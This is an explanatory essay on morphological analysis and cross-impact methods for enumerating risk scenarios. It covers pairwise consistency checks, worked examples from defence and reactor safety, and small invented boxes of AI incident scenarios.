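# Morphological analysis and cross-impact methods for enumerating AI risk scenarios

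## What a scenario combination is and where free-form brainstorming leaves gaps

Morphological analysis and cross-impact methods are techniques for constructing scenarios, which are descriptions of how events could turn out. An analyst starts with the variables that could shape an outcome, gives each a few possible values, and works through how those values can combine. Planners in defence, energy and technology forecasting have used both techniques for decades. More recently, researchers have tried them on the risks of advanced AI, where there is little history to extrapolate from and much may depend on how technical, commercial and political developments coincide.

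The usual alternative is to have knowledgeable people brainstorm together, which is quicker and often works well enough. A more laborious method is worth considering because a risk estimate can include only the scenarios someone has listed.

### Why a risk estimate depends on a list

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the definition of risk that much of safety engineering still uses. They said a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They wrote the answer as a set of triplets, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would cause. Because each probability and damage estimate belongs to a listed scenario, a scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the calculated risk, however likely or destructive it is.

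Nuclear regulators call the resulting doubt completeness uncertainty. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, define it as the uncertainty that comes from contributors to risk that the model leaves out. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's standard form of the triplet list.) Some of these contributors are known. For example, a plant may have no earthquake model, or its analysts may have skipped accidents during shutdown because they expected them to matter little. Analysts can check a known omission with a bounding analysis, in which they assume a deliberately pessimistic value and confirm that the item still makes no real difference. Nobody can do this for a scenario that nobody has recognised, and Drouin and colleagues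 leave those to other protections, such as safety margins.

The engineering record gives some idea of how much risk an assessment can miss. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares estimates from a late model of the Space Shuttle, which included the lessons of both fatal accidents, with estimates from the same model without those lessons. Before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the risk to the crew was about five times what a detailed assessment at the time would have found. The paper also compares the 1975 Reactor Safety Study's prediction of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years with the worldwide record of three melts in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 5,000. Three accidents are a small sample, and the study covered American plants while the count includes Chernobyl. The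 Shuttle figure also combines scenarios that nobody had thought of with dangers that engineers knew about and underrated. Even so, errors of this size are large enough to change a decision.

Kaplan and Garrick had already answered a general form of this objection. Their imagined critic worries that any analysis is finite while the list of possible scenarios is infinite, so it will miss scenarios nobody thought of. One of their two replies is that the same limitation applies to whatever he would do instead of building reactors, so it cannot favour one option over another. The rocket data in Benjamin and colleagues weaken this reply, because they show that the list for a new technology can be far less complete than the list for a mature one. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz launchers, the early chance of failure from all causes was about ten times the chance from causes then understood. For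 the American Atlas it was about three times, and for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket, the two figures were roughly equal.

Their other reply was to add a category called "other" to the end of the list and estimate its probability from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. If unlisted accidents occur independently at a steady rate of φ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−φT). Ten years without one practically rule out a rate of one a year, which would produce such a run with a probability of about 0.00005. But a rate of one a century would produce the same run about nine times out of ten, so those ten years are almost no evidence against it. For a young technology, the method can therefore rule out frequent unlisted accidents but little else.

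Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, approached the gap from the opposite direction. If known and unknown causes of failure are independent, the total probability of failure is

P(total) = P(known) + P(unknown) − P(known) × P(unknown),

and an analyst who reports only P(known) has silently set P(unknown) to zero. They proposed to judge P(total) from the record of similar systems and to solve for the missing term. Launch vehicles, for example, have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a calculation that gives a new rocket one in 500 has probably left something out. This needs a family of comparable systems with a track record. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, name the lack of historical data as one source of uncertainty about AI,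 which makes both repairs hard to use there. What remains is to improve the list. It has room for improvement: Touzet and colleagues found that published AI risk scenarios tend to stay within one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and usually do not follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

### Factors, states and the scenario space

These methods define a scenario as a choice of one state for every factor, which is stricter than treating it as a story. A factor is a variable that shapes the outcome, and a state is one of the values it can take. (A factor is called a "parameter" in the literature on morphological analysis and a "descriptor" in the literature on cross-impact balances, a later variant of the cross-impact approach.) The scenario space is the set of all possible scenarios, and its size is the product of the number of states for each factor.

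An invented example has three factors: oversight of AI developers (strict or lax), access to the strongest models (closed, licensed or open) and competition between developers (slow or fast). These give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 scenarios, including "strict oversight, open access, fast competition". Each scenario is still a broad category. Kaplan and Garrick noted the same of their own lists, in which the single entry "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes.

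Twelve scenarios fit on a page, but each additional factor multiplies the number of scenarios by its number of states, and the total soon becomes unmanageable. The last column below is based on one minute of thought per scenario and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Factors, with three states each | Scenarios | Time to consider them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 243 | about 4 hours |
| 10 | 59,049 | about half a working year |
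| 15 | 14,348,907 | about 120 working years |

Fifteen factors is a reasonable number for a question about AI and society, so anyone who wants to work from the full space needs to prune it. Pruning is any step that cuts the space down to the scenarios that will be studied.

### What a free-form session leaves out

In a free-form session, participants propose ways things could go wrong, vary them or object to them, and then write up a handful that held the group's attention. Which scenarios come up depends on what comes to mind. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reviews research on availability, the tendency to judge an event likely when instances of it are easy to imagine or recall, which gives recent and vivid events too much weight. It cites work on flood plain residents, who tended to treat the floods they had recently experienced as the upper limit of what they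 needed to worry about. These findings concern judged likelihood. Extending them to scenario generation is an inference, but a small one, since participants can only propose what occurs to them.

In the invented case above, a group could easily produce "lax, open, fast" as its disaster and "strict, closed, slow" as its happy ending, and stop there. The ten mixed cases make less obvious stories, so the group might miss them. Everett and Dezfuli report that the scenarios engineering analysts leave out typically involve organisational problems or complex interactions inside the system, which is consistent with this. Long lists can have gaps too. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) describes one brainstormed list of sources of existential risk from AI as "extensive but unstructured", and a reader of an unstructured list can't tell which combinations its makers never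 considered.

People are also poor at noticing that a list is incomplete. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which students looked at a fault tree, a branching diagram of causes, for a car that fails to start. One group saw six named branches plus "all other problems", while two other groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. In one comparison, the removed branches were the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The share assigned to "other" should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8 per cent to account for them, but it only doubled. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In a follow-up, people with a shortened tree also thought starting failures were less likely overall.

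Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. Knowledge seems to help somewhat. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject still moved too little into the residual category, but they were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less. *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012, a reprint of the original study) reports that people also thought a branch more important when the experimenters split it into two.

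These results concern cars, a closed and familiar subject, and the participants assessed a list someone else had written. The results therefore don't measure how many scenarios a group fails to produce, but they weaken the idea that experts reviewing a finished set of scenarios will notice that something is missing.

### Missing combinations and missing factors

A scenario can be absent because nobody combined its factors and states, although all of them were listed (a missing combination), or because it needs a factor or state that nobody listed (a missing factor). These two gaps need different remedies.

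The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a clear case of a missing factor. Benjamin and colleagues attribute the core melt mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. The Reactor Safety Study had omitted this factor when it estimated how often emergency cooling water would fail to arrive, so its analysts could have combined every item in that estimate with every other and still missed the accident.

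The loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003 is harder to classify. Insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured the edge of the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole on re-entry. The design drawings showed both the foam and the wing. The accident was a missing combination if an analyst's list included the state "foam breaks off in a piece heavy enough to puncture a panel", but a missing factor if the list gave the tank only the states "intact" and "leaking". The classification therefore depends on how finely the analyst has divided the states, and the practical test is whether the listed states are enough to describe the scenario.

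Systematic combination covers every combination of the listed factors, but it doesn't directly address factors missing from the list. Writing the factors down may help, since an outsider can then object to the list. However, the fault-tree experiments are a warning that people working from a tidy table may be as slow to notice a missing factor as the students and mechanics were.

### Two families of method, and what evidence could show

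In morphological analysis, analysts list the factors and their possible states in a table called a morphological box, from which they can read off every combination. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky popularised the box. Analysts then check each pair of states from different factors and drop every scenario containing a pair that could not hold at once. This is manageable because the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of combinations. Fifteen factors with three states each give 14.3 million scenarios but only 945 pairs.

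Cross-impact methods, which Theodore Gordon, Olaf Helmer and H. Hayward developed in the 1960s, use expert estimates of how one event or state changes the chance of another, or the support for it. Experts enter these estimates in a table called a cross-impact matrix, and a calculation then picks out the scenarios that the influences favour. A consistency check can miss these influences. For example, it would keep strict oversight and fast competition together because they can coexist, even if fast competition makes strict oversight harder to sustain.

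Either way of pruning can reintroduce gaps that the full set of combinations had closed. In the fifteen-factor example, wrongly ruling out one pair of values removes a ninth of all scenarios, or about 1.6 million. The evidence therefore needs to show whether, after pruning, people who cross their factors still have important scenarios that they would have missed in free-form brainstorming.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and none is sufficient alone. Mathematical proof can establish what follows from a given list and set of judgements, for instance that a check removes only scenarios with a barred pair, or that a small selection includes every pair of states. It can't establish that the list was the right one. Controlled experiments, in which some people generate ideas freely and others use a structured technique on the same problem, can show that the technique caused a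 difference. But they tend to be short, and the number of ideas is a weak measure of whether people found a scenario that matters.

Researchers can check a published set of scenarios by recasting them as combinations of factors, generating the remaining combinations and looking for plausible ones that the experts left out. This can reveal gaps in real studies, but the result depends on the researcher's own choice of factors and judgements about what is plausible. Researchers can test those judgements more directly by having several experts fill in the same table, or one expert fill it in twice, and seeing how much the surviving scenarios change. Agreement would show that the procedure is repeatable, which is necessary for trusting it, but the judgements could still be wrong.

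Finally, some projects, including AI projects, have reported how many combinations they began with, how they cut them and what they kept. These reports are the best source on the resources these methods require and on what pruning discards in practice. The projects rarely ran a free-form session for comparison, so readers usually cannot tell which scenarios a good conversation would have produced anyway.

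## The morphological box and the pairwise consistency check

Fritz Zwicky (1898–1974), who popularised the morphological box, was an astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology known for finding early evidence of dark matter. He also helped found the rocket company Aerojet, and *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis* (Ritchey, 1998) traces several of his patents on jet and rocket propulsion to the method. Zwicky called the approach "totality research" because he wanted to derive every solution to a problem, including those that experience would never suggest.

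In one of his exercises, he listed ten forms of energy and crossed the list with itself, so that each conversion of one form into another had its own cell. Ritchey's shortened version uses five forms (kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal and nuclear) and three stages (the form the energy starts in, the form it travels in and the form it is stored in), which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations. The combination kinetic, electrical, chemical describes a hydroelectric plant charging a battery, and chemical, thermal, kinetic describes a combustion engine driving a flywheel. Other combinations match no familiar machine, and anyone working down the list has to ask whether one could exist.

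Zwicky described five steps: state the problem concisely, list every factor that might matter, build the box, examine all the combinations in it, and put the best ones into practice. The fourth step is feasible for 125 combinations, but the Swedish Morphological Society says a typical box has between 50,000 and 5 million. According to Ritchey, Russell Rhyne in California and Ute von Reibnitz in Switzerland independently worked out a systematic way round this in the 1980s. Their method was to judge pairs of states and use those judgements to decide which combinations to drop. Ritchey, then at Sweden's defence research agency, added the software. Since 1995 he has directed more than 100 projects with it, mostly for government agencies, companies and non-profit organisations. Most of what follows about how the check works in practice comes from him.

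### How a group works through the box

Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, explains the procedure with a box from a project to evaluate the Swedish rescue services' preparedness for accidents with hazardous materials. The box has five factors, including the level of planning, the level of training and the equipment available. Four of the factors have four states and one has three, which gives 768 combinations but only 144 pairs of states from different factors.

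The group takes two factors at a time and first asks whether one directly limits the other. If it doesn't, every pair between them stays open. If it does, the group judges the pairs one by one. For a rescue service, for example, the group judged that a full preparedness plan fits well with a broad programme of joint training but can't be combined with staff who have only basic education. Ritchey marks a good fit with a dash, a possible but doubtful pair with a K and a barred pair with an X. Someone writes down the reason for each mark that isn't obvious, because people forget their reasons quickly and outsiders will ask for them. The software then discards every combination that contains a pair marked X.

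The opening question about direct limits prevents a common mistake. Suppose three of the factors are the developer (university or large company), its computing power (small or large) and the capability of its model (ordinary or frontier). A group might rule out pairing "university" with "frontier" because universities lack the computers. But that reason depends on computing power, which is already a factor in the box. If the group has allowed "university" with "large computing power", perhaps because a government could lend a university its national cluster, ruling out the first pair deletes a scenario that the other judgements permit. Ritchey warns that newcomers over-constrain their boxes in this way because they look for a conflict between every two factors.

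The marks have no direction, unlike the scores in a cross-impact balance, which measure how strongly one state promotes or hinders another.

Once the marks are complete, the surviving combinations work as an if-then model in which the analyst fixes one or more states and sees which others are compatible with them. *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022) describes a box for reorganising the Swedish defence research agency, with seven factors and 186,624 combinations. Fixing the type of organisation as "official state agency" left only two possible leadership cultures. The analyst could also start with the employees and their incentives and see what sort of organisation was compatible with them. A group studying AI could fix "open access" and list the forms of oversight compatible with it, but this wouldn't show that open access brings them about.

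Few groups finish checking the pairs without changing the box. Ritchey calls the check a "garbage detector" because people often find that they mean different things by a word they have used for years when they have to say whether what it describes can coexist with something else. The group can also use the marks to see when the states are too fine or too coarse. It can merge neighbouring states that receive the same marks everywhere, and it has to split a state that is too broad to distinguish cases that matter.

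### Grounds for barring a pair

Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for an X: logical, empirical and normative.

A logical constraint rules out a pair of states whose meanings contradict each other, so no evidence is needed to exclude the pair. Ritchey's example comes from a study of Sweden's bomb shelter programme in the 1990s. The factor for where to build included the state "only largest cities", which conflicts with the state "all get same shelter quality" under the factor for policy aims. Some modellers object that well-chosen factors should never contradict each other. Ritchey disagrees because one factor came from an economic and technical study and the other from a government programme, and it was useful to find that they clashed.

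An empirical bar depends on how the world works. In a study for a disaster research centre in Kobe, Japan, the group crossed types of hazard with strategies for reducing risk and barred pairing "earthquake" with any strategy of preventing the hazard. Ritchey adds that earthquakes can't be prevented *yet*. Such a judgement can go out of date, and a group that bars a pair because of what AI systems can't yet do should expect to revisit it soon.

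Normative bars exclude what the group thinks ought not to happen. Some concern good practice. The fire chiefs and engineers in the rescue-services project agreed that a service could own specialised equipment without the training to use it, but barred the pair because buying the equipment would be bad policy. Other bars are ethical. In workshops for an education ministry, one question was which purposes, if any, could justify assessing pupils' moral values. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, advises groups to make only logical and empirical judgements at first, so that they find out what is possible before deciding what is desirable.

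The advice should be stricter for risk scenarios. Someone choosing a strategy can reasonably discard bad ones, but a risk analyst is looking for bad outcomes. The rescue service chiefs, for example, reported that mismatches such as expensive equipment with untrained staff had caused problems in the past, which is a reason to study that combination rather than delete it.

Ritchey's definition of an empirical constraint covers relationships that are "highly improbable" as well as impossible ones, and the difference matters for a risk estimate. In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, an improbable scenario stays on the list with a low probability, and it can still account for much of the total risk if the damage is large enough. Marking a pair X removes every scenario that contains it, which amounts to giving those scenarios a probability of zero. A group can avoid this by using Ritchey's K mark instead,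 provided the software keeps K pairs when it generates the final set.

### How many scenarios survive

With N factors of v states each, the box has v^N combinations and the group has ½N(N − 1)v² pairs to judge. Seven factors of seven states give 823,543 combinations and 21 × 49 = 1,029 pairs. At a minute each, the combinations would take almost seven working years and the pairs about 17 hours, although a pair the group disagrees about can take much longer.

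The check can remove most combinations even when the group bars few pairs. With seven factors, each combination contains 21 pairs. If the group bars each pair independently with a probability of 10 per cent, a combination survives only if all 21 of its pairs do, which happens with probability 0.9²¹, or about 11 per cent. If the group bars each pair with a probability of 20 per cent, the chance of survival is 0.8²¹, or about 0.9 per cent.

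| Factors, with seven states each | Combinations | Pairs to judge | Survivors if 10% of pairs are barred | Survivors if 20% of pairs are barred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 343 | 147 | 250 (73%) | 176 (51%) |
| 5 | 16,807 | 490 | about 5,900 (35%) | about 1,800 (11%) |
| 7 | 823,543 | 1,029 | about 90,000 (11%) | about 7,600 (0.9%) |
| 9 | 40,353,607 | 1,764 | about 909,000 (2.3%) | about 13,100 (0.03%) |

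Practitioners report reductions in the same range. In 1998 Ritchey wrote that 99 per cent or more of the combinations are usually ruled out, leaving 50 to 500. In 2015 he wrote that between 1 and 10 per cent remain in most boxes, and the 2022 overview gives a reduction of 90 or even 99 per cent. In the simplified bomb shelter box, 45 of 2,304 combinations remained, or 2 per cent. With seven factors, the group needs to rule out only about a tenth of the pairs for a 90 per cent reduction, and about a fifth for a 99 per cent reduction.

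A large reduction is therefore weak evidence that a group understood its subject, because barring a tenth of the pairs at random would achieve roughly the same reduction. A single careless X among the 1,029 judgements would rule out 16,807 combinations.

The table also shows that the number of surviving scenarios keeps rising as factors are added, even though the percentage falls. Nobody can study 90,000 scenarios, so the check often has to be followed by further selection, for instance with a covering array, a small set of scenarios that still includes every pair of states.

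Ritchey notes that long-term scenario models often keep a large share of their combinations after the consistency check, because it is hard to be confident that a development many years away is impossible. Much of the interest in AI risk concerns such developments. A group that is honest about how little it knows may rule out hardly any combinations, so one that gets down to a dozen scenarios has probably made some bold assumptions.

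### How one judgement removed the invasion scenario

A Norwegian defence study is useful here because its full table of judgements is public. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes how a small group of experts built scenarios for the Norwegian Chief of Defence, intended to cover every external challenge to the country's security. The group used four factors: the actor (four values, from a foreign state to individuals), its goal (four), its method (eight) and its means (six). This gave 768 combinations and 176 pairs of values.

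The experts barred 119 of the pairs, about two-thirds. If the barred pairs were independent, the calculation above would predict less than one remaining combination. In fact 12 remained, because barred pairs rule out the same combinations more often than the calculation assumes. For example, more than one barred pair rules out a business that seizes territory with a large military force. The independence formula is therefore a rough guide and can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

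Johansen sorted the 12 remaining combinations into six classes, from strategic attack down to routine military operations in peacetime. None involves an attempt to overthrow the Norwegian government, although "regime change" was one of the four goals and appeared in 192 of the original combinations. The main reason is a single empirical judgement, that no state could take military control of the whole country, which the group thought regime change would require. Russia was the only state that might attempt this, and the group concluded that it lacked the capacity, given the forces it would have to assemble and the time Norway and NATO would have to respond. The group therefore ruled out pairing "state" with "military control over entire territory", which eliminated every regime-change scenario.

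The judgement may well have been right, but it was an estimate of one country's capacity "today and in a foreseeable future", and it removed the most extreme scenario from a study that Johansen justifies partly by the need to plan for rare and extreme events. He recommends testing how the results change when the judgements change. The recorded judgements are also useful because a reader who disagrees about Russia can find the cell, change it and see which scenarios return. A reader could not do this with a brainstormed list that happened to omit invasion.

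### A small box for AI incidents

A small invented box for AI incidents has the same problem. "Open weights" means anyone can download the model, "API" means outsiders use it over the internet on the developer's terms, and "internal deployment" means it runs only inside the developer's organisation.

| Actor | Access | Intent | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer staff | Open weights | Accident | Consumer |
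| Outside attacker | API | Deliberate | Business |
| AI system on its own | Internal deployment | | Critical infrastructure |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 scenarios and 45 pairs of states to check. Checking them soon exposes some loose definitions. "Internal deployment" is inconsistent with "consumer" if the setting means where the model runs, but not if it means where the harm occurs, since a model used inside a company could introduce a fault into a consumer product. The group also has to decide what "deliberate" means when the actor is an AI system. The word might cover a system that pursues a goal its developers never intended, or the group might reserve it for people and add a third state.

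Now suppose the group bars two pairs. The first is "outside attacker" with "accident", which is a contradiction if intent refers to the act itself. (If it referred to the harm, the pair would be possible, because a computer worm can spread much further than its author wanted.) Barring this pair removes nine scenarios. The second is "outside attacker" with "internal deployment", which the group bars on the reasoning that outsiders can't reach a model the developer keeps to itself. This pair appears in six scenarios, three of which are already gone, so 54 − 9 − 3 = 42 remain.

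The first exclusion loses nothing, but the second removes three more scenarios that are worth keeping. These are deliberate attacks through an internal deployment, one for each setting, and they include attacks by someone who has taken over an employee's account. Such an attack may be unlikely, but it is possible, and it could give the attacker access to a model more capable than any the developer has released. If the group had marked the pair K, it would have kept 45 scenarios instead of 42, which is a small increase.

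### What the box does and does not complete

Zwicky claimed that the method tries to derive "all the solutions of any given problem". Part of this can be proved. The box contains every combination of the listed states by construction. If every barred pair is truly impossible, the pairwise check removes no scenario that could happen, because all the pairs in a possible scenario can occur together and so none of them is barred. The employee's account and the Norwegian invasion show how the check can remove possible scenarios when a bar is really a guess about likelihood.

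A scenario can pass the pairwise check and still be impossible. Suppose there are three AI laboratories, A, B and C, with no ties between them, and three yes-or-no factors: whether A is ahead of B, whether B is ahead of C, and whether C is ahead of A. Any two answers can be true together. But three "yes" answers would put each laboratory ahead of the next in a circle, and three "no" answers would make the same circle in reverse. A check that looks only at pairs therefore keeps all eight combinations, although these two are impossible. Budgets produce the same effect, since a developer with little money might be able to afford a large training run or a large safety team, but not both.

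Errors of this type leave extra scenarios to read but create no gaps, so they are the less serious kind for risk work. The danger is that a group will try to remove the impossible circle by barring one of its pairs, which would also delete a possible ordering of the laboratories. Practitioners usually leave a pair open if it is possible under any circumstances. Software can also record judgements about three or more states at once, but if a problem needs many of these, a Bayesian network, which represents causes and their probabilities explicitly, is probably a better choice.

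The box and the consistency check cover only the factors and states that have been listed. In the AI example, an attacker who steals a copy of the model's weights has no entry under "access", so the scenario is absent from all 54 combinations. An employee who works with an outside attacker is absent too, because each scenario takes one state per factor. Johansen's article shows how easily a tidy box can hide this limit. He claims that the classification ensures that every generic security challenge is represented, then asks whether some scenarios might lie outside the defined limits. He answers that "of course" nobody can be certain there are none, and considers this no different from any other scientific process. That is a fair answer, but it means that his claim to represent every challenge can only apply to the factors and states his experts chose.

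Ritchey's simplest reply to the problem of incomplete lists is to include states that seem dubious and use the pair judgements to expose them, because excluding them early hides a result. If states aren't mutually exclusive, he lets the group use a factor that takes several at once, which would accommodate the employee and the attacker acting together. He also asks groups to keep an open mind about strange combinations, since a pair that looks absurd may turn out to describe something new.

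His most specific safeguard applies when a state of one factor is incompatible with every state of another. His software then stops until the group adds a value such as "none of the above" or "not relevant". Johansen's table would have triggered this rule, because it has no actor compatible with "military control over entire territory". Adding "other actor" could have kept a full invasion in the set until someone decided who might carry it out.

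But a "none of the above" state makes a list exhaustive only formally. It resembles the "other" category that Kaplan and Garrick added to their list, and it doesn't describe anything an analyst could plan for. Students in the car experiment underestimated "all other problems," which is a reason to doubt that groups will give this state much thought.

Ritchey also makes a stronger claim, that incomplete ranges of states show up immediately when the pair judgements begin. This is plausible when a state has no compatible partner, since the group sees a row of Xs. It is much less plausible for a factor that nobody listed, such as the diagnostic equipment at Three Mile Island, because the matrix has no row for it. Analysts might still notice such a factor while arguing about the others, and Ritchey thinks a large part of the method's purpose is to get experts from different fields to argue. But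 that benefit comes from the discussion, and the combinatorics can't guarantee it.

Ritchey's claims rest mainly on his own projects. In his doctoral thesis, *Combining quantitative and qualitative aspects of problem structuring in computational morphological analysis*, Garvey (2016) reports "little evidence of demonstrable outcomes" in the literature and describes the method's uptake as patchy. He blames this mainly on inadequate software, inflexible procedures and the method's generic image, but he built and sold software for the method, so he had an interest in blaming problems that better software could fix.

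## Cross-impact matrices with probabilities

Cross-impact analysis began as an attempt to express as probabilities how much one state raises or lowers the chance of another. A risk estimate needs this information, and a pairwise consistency check doesn't provide it. In its original form, the method treats every factor as an event that either has or hasn't happened by some date, so ten events give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scenarios.

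### From a card game to a formula

Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, traces the idea to *Future*, a game he and Olaf Helmer designed in the mid-1960s for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company to give away at its centenary. Each card described a future event and its probability. The player rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened and, if it did, turned the card over to see how it changed the chances of other events. Players could also invest in an event, so a good strategy might be to invest in a minor event that would raise the probability of a more important one.

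Forecasters at the time often used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see the group's answers and then estimate again. A panel that forecasts events one at a time can produce a list of individually likely events that tend to prevent each other. Schindler (1979) compares the early versions of cross-impact analysis in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, and describes the method as partly a response to criticism of Delphi.

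Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program in 1968. When an event m happened, the program changed the probability of each undecided event by a formula that can be written as

P′ = P + kS × (t − tₘ)/t × P(1 − P).

Here P is the event's probability before m happens and P′ its probability afterwards. The mode k is +1 if m makes the event more likely and −1 if it makes it less likely, and the strength S runs from 0 to 1. The forecast looks t years ahead, and m happens after tₘ years, so an early event has more influence than a late one. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.2 in a ten-year forecast, and something that encourages it with a strength of 0.5 happens in year four. The new probability is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.248. (Schindler writes the formula as P′ = aP² + (1 − a)P and gives encouraging events a positive a. That would lower the probability, so the sign has to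 be the other way round.)

The program then played out the events in the same way as the game:

1. Pick an undecided event at random, taking first any event that has to come before others.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. The event happens if the number is below its current probability.
3. If it happens, use the formula to update all the other undecided events. If it doesn't, leave them alone.
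4. Repeat until every event is decided, which gives one scenario.

Gordon and Hayward ran this 1,000 times and took the share of runs in which an event happened as its revised probability. They tried it on the past decision to deploy the Minuteman missile and on the future of transport, where the probability of fast underground trains rose the most. They supplied the estimates themselves, so these trials showed that the program worked but gave little evidence of whether its forecasts were good.

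An analyst can also change an input and run the program again. In a later example about the chemical industry, Gordon set the probability that computers would take over much of chemical research to 100 per cent. The probability of declining returns on conventional research then fell from 20 to 13 per cent.

The authors chose the quadratic formula partly for convenience, and they suggested trying others. Selwyn Enzer, who worked with Gordon at the Institute for the Future, pointed out that it allows only small changes to the probabilities of initially unlikely events. P′ can never exceed 2P in one update, so no single event can raise a probability of 1 per cent above 2 per cent, however strong its influence. This is a serious fault in a risk model, where the concern may be that one development would make a rare disaster fifty times more likely.

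Enzer replaced the quadratic formula with one that multiplies the odds, P/(1 − P), by a fixed factor. A factor of 20 raises an event's probability from 20 to 83 per cent, while the quadratic formula could raise it only to 36. He also adjusted the probabilities of the other events when an event failed to happen. The original program didn't, which pushes probabilities upwards when events encourage each other. For two events that each start at 50 per cent and encourage each other at full strength with no delay, the original program raises both to about 56 per cent. If the expert had already allowed for the other event when choosing 50 per cent, the program counts the influence twice.

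### When the judgements contradict each other

Experts who fill in a cross-impact matrix estimate the probability of each event, both overall and given each of the other events separately. These estimates constrain each other. Suppose A is "a strict AI safety law is in force by 2035" and B is "a major AI accident happens before 2035". An expert estimates that P(A) = 0.3, P(B) = 0.2, and P(A|B), the probability of the law given the accident, is 0.9. The probability of both is then 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. It must also equal P(A) × P(B|A), so P(B|A) must be 0.18/0.3 = 0.6. If the expert estimates P(B|A) as 0.4, the estimates are inconsistent, because the probability of both would then be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12.

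Looking at one answer at a time won't necessarily reveal this. Gordon gives limits for each conditional probability, which in this case are

(P(A) + P(B) − 1)/P(A) ≤ P(B|A) ≤ P(B)/P(A).

The lower limit is negative here, so the permitted range is 0 to about 0.67, which includes 0.4. Gordon's illustrative matrix has the same fault. In it, two events have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.40. The second rises to 0.50 if the first happens, and the first rises to 0.60 if the second happens. Every number is within its limits, but the probability that both events happen is 0.125 when calculated as 0.25 × 0.50 and 0.24 when calculated as 0.40 × 0.60.

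The fault may lie in the question rather than the expert. Schindler quotes two critics, Mitchell and Tydeman, who reported that respondents were often confused by such questions and frequently answered one about order instead: "if B happened first, how likely would A be afterwards?" On that reading, an expert could reasonably say that an accident would raise the chance of a law to 0.9 and that a law would lower the chance of an accident to 0.1.

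These answers are sensible as causal claims, but they can't both be ordinary conditional probabilities. Conditional probability ignores the order of events, so if laws mostly follow accidents, learning that there is a law in 2035 makes it more likely that there was an accident, even though the law itself prevents accidents. In probability theory, if learning B makes A more likely, then learning A must make B more likely, but an accident can lead to a law that then makes accidents less likely. Enzer and a colleague, Alter, later concluded that conditional probabilities don't apply directly to causal situations, and Murray Turoff had reached the same conclusion in 1972.

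### Dalkey, Turoff and SMIC

In the early 1970s, Norman Dalkey repaired the cross-impact method by treating the matrix as a set of statements about one probability distribution. His method finds scenario probabilities that fit the matrix, which is possible only if the matrix obeys the laws of probability. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, describe it as one of the first methods to compute probabilities for whole scenarios.

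Fitting the whole matrix is a stricter test than checking each pair. For example, an expert might say that three events each have a probability of 0.5 and that no two of them can happen together. Each pair is consistent on its own, but the three probabilities add up to 1.5, and the total for mutually exclusive events can't exceed 1. Dalkey's approach therefore requires consistent judgements, which Roponen and Salo note are not easy for experts to provide.

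Turoff instead took the answers to be causal and assumed that people would give a consistent set if they could see the consequences of what they had said. His respondents worked at a computer, looked at the results of their estimates and revised them until the model behaved as they expected. Writing φ(P) for the logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), his model is

φ(Pᵢ) = γᵢ + Σ Cᵢₖ Pₖ,

where Cᵢₖ is the influence of event k on event i, and γᵢ stands for everything that influences event i but isn't on the list. If Rᵢⱼ is the expert's estimate for event i assuming event j is certain, then Cᵢⱼ = (φ(Rᵢⱼ) − φ(Pᵢ))/(1 − Pⱼ).

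For the earlier example of the law and the accident, C is about 3.8. The model then gives the law a probability of 0.167 if there is certainly no accident, while ordinary probability theory gives (0.3 − 0.18)/0.8 = 0.15. The difference is small, but it shows that Turoff's numbers aren't conditional probabilities, so analysts can't safely use them in calculations that assume they are.

The term γ accounts for factors that nobody listed, but it doesn't identify them, and it assumes that their influence stays the same when the listed events change. Turoff's way of building scenarios also suits risk work poorly. According to Gordon, he assumed that events with a probability below 0.5 don't happen and that the others do. A disaster that starts with several unlikely events would rarely appear in a scenario built this way. Turoff's approach has remained in use, however. Ramirez de la Huerga, Bañuls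 and Turoff (2015) combined cross-impact analysis with a technique for mapping the structure of influences, and applied it to 18 critical events at an industrial plant.

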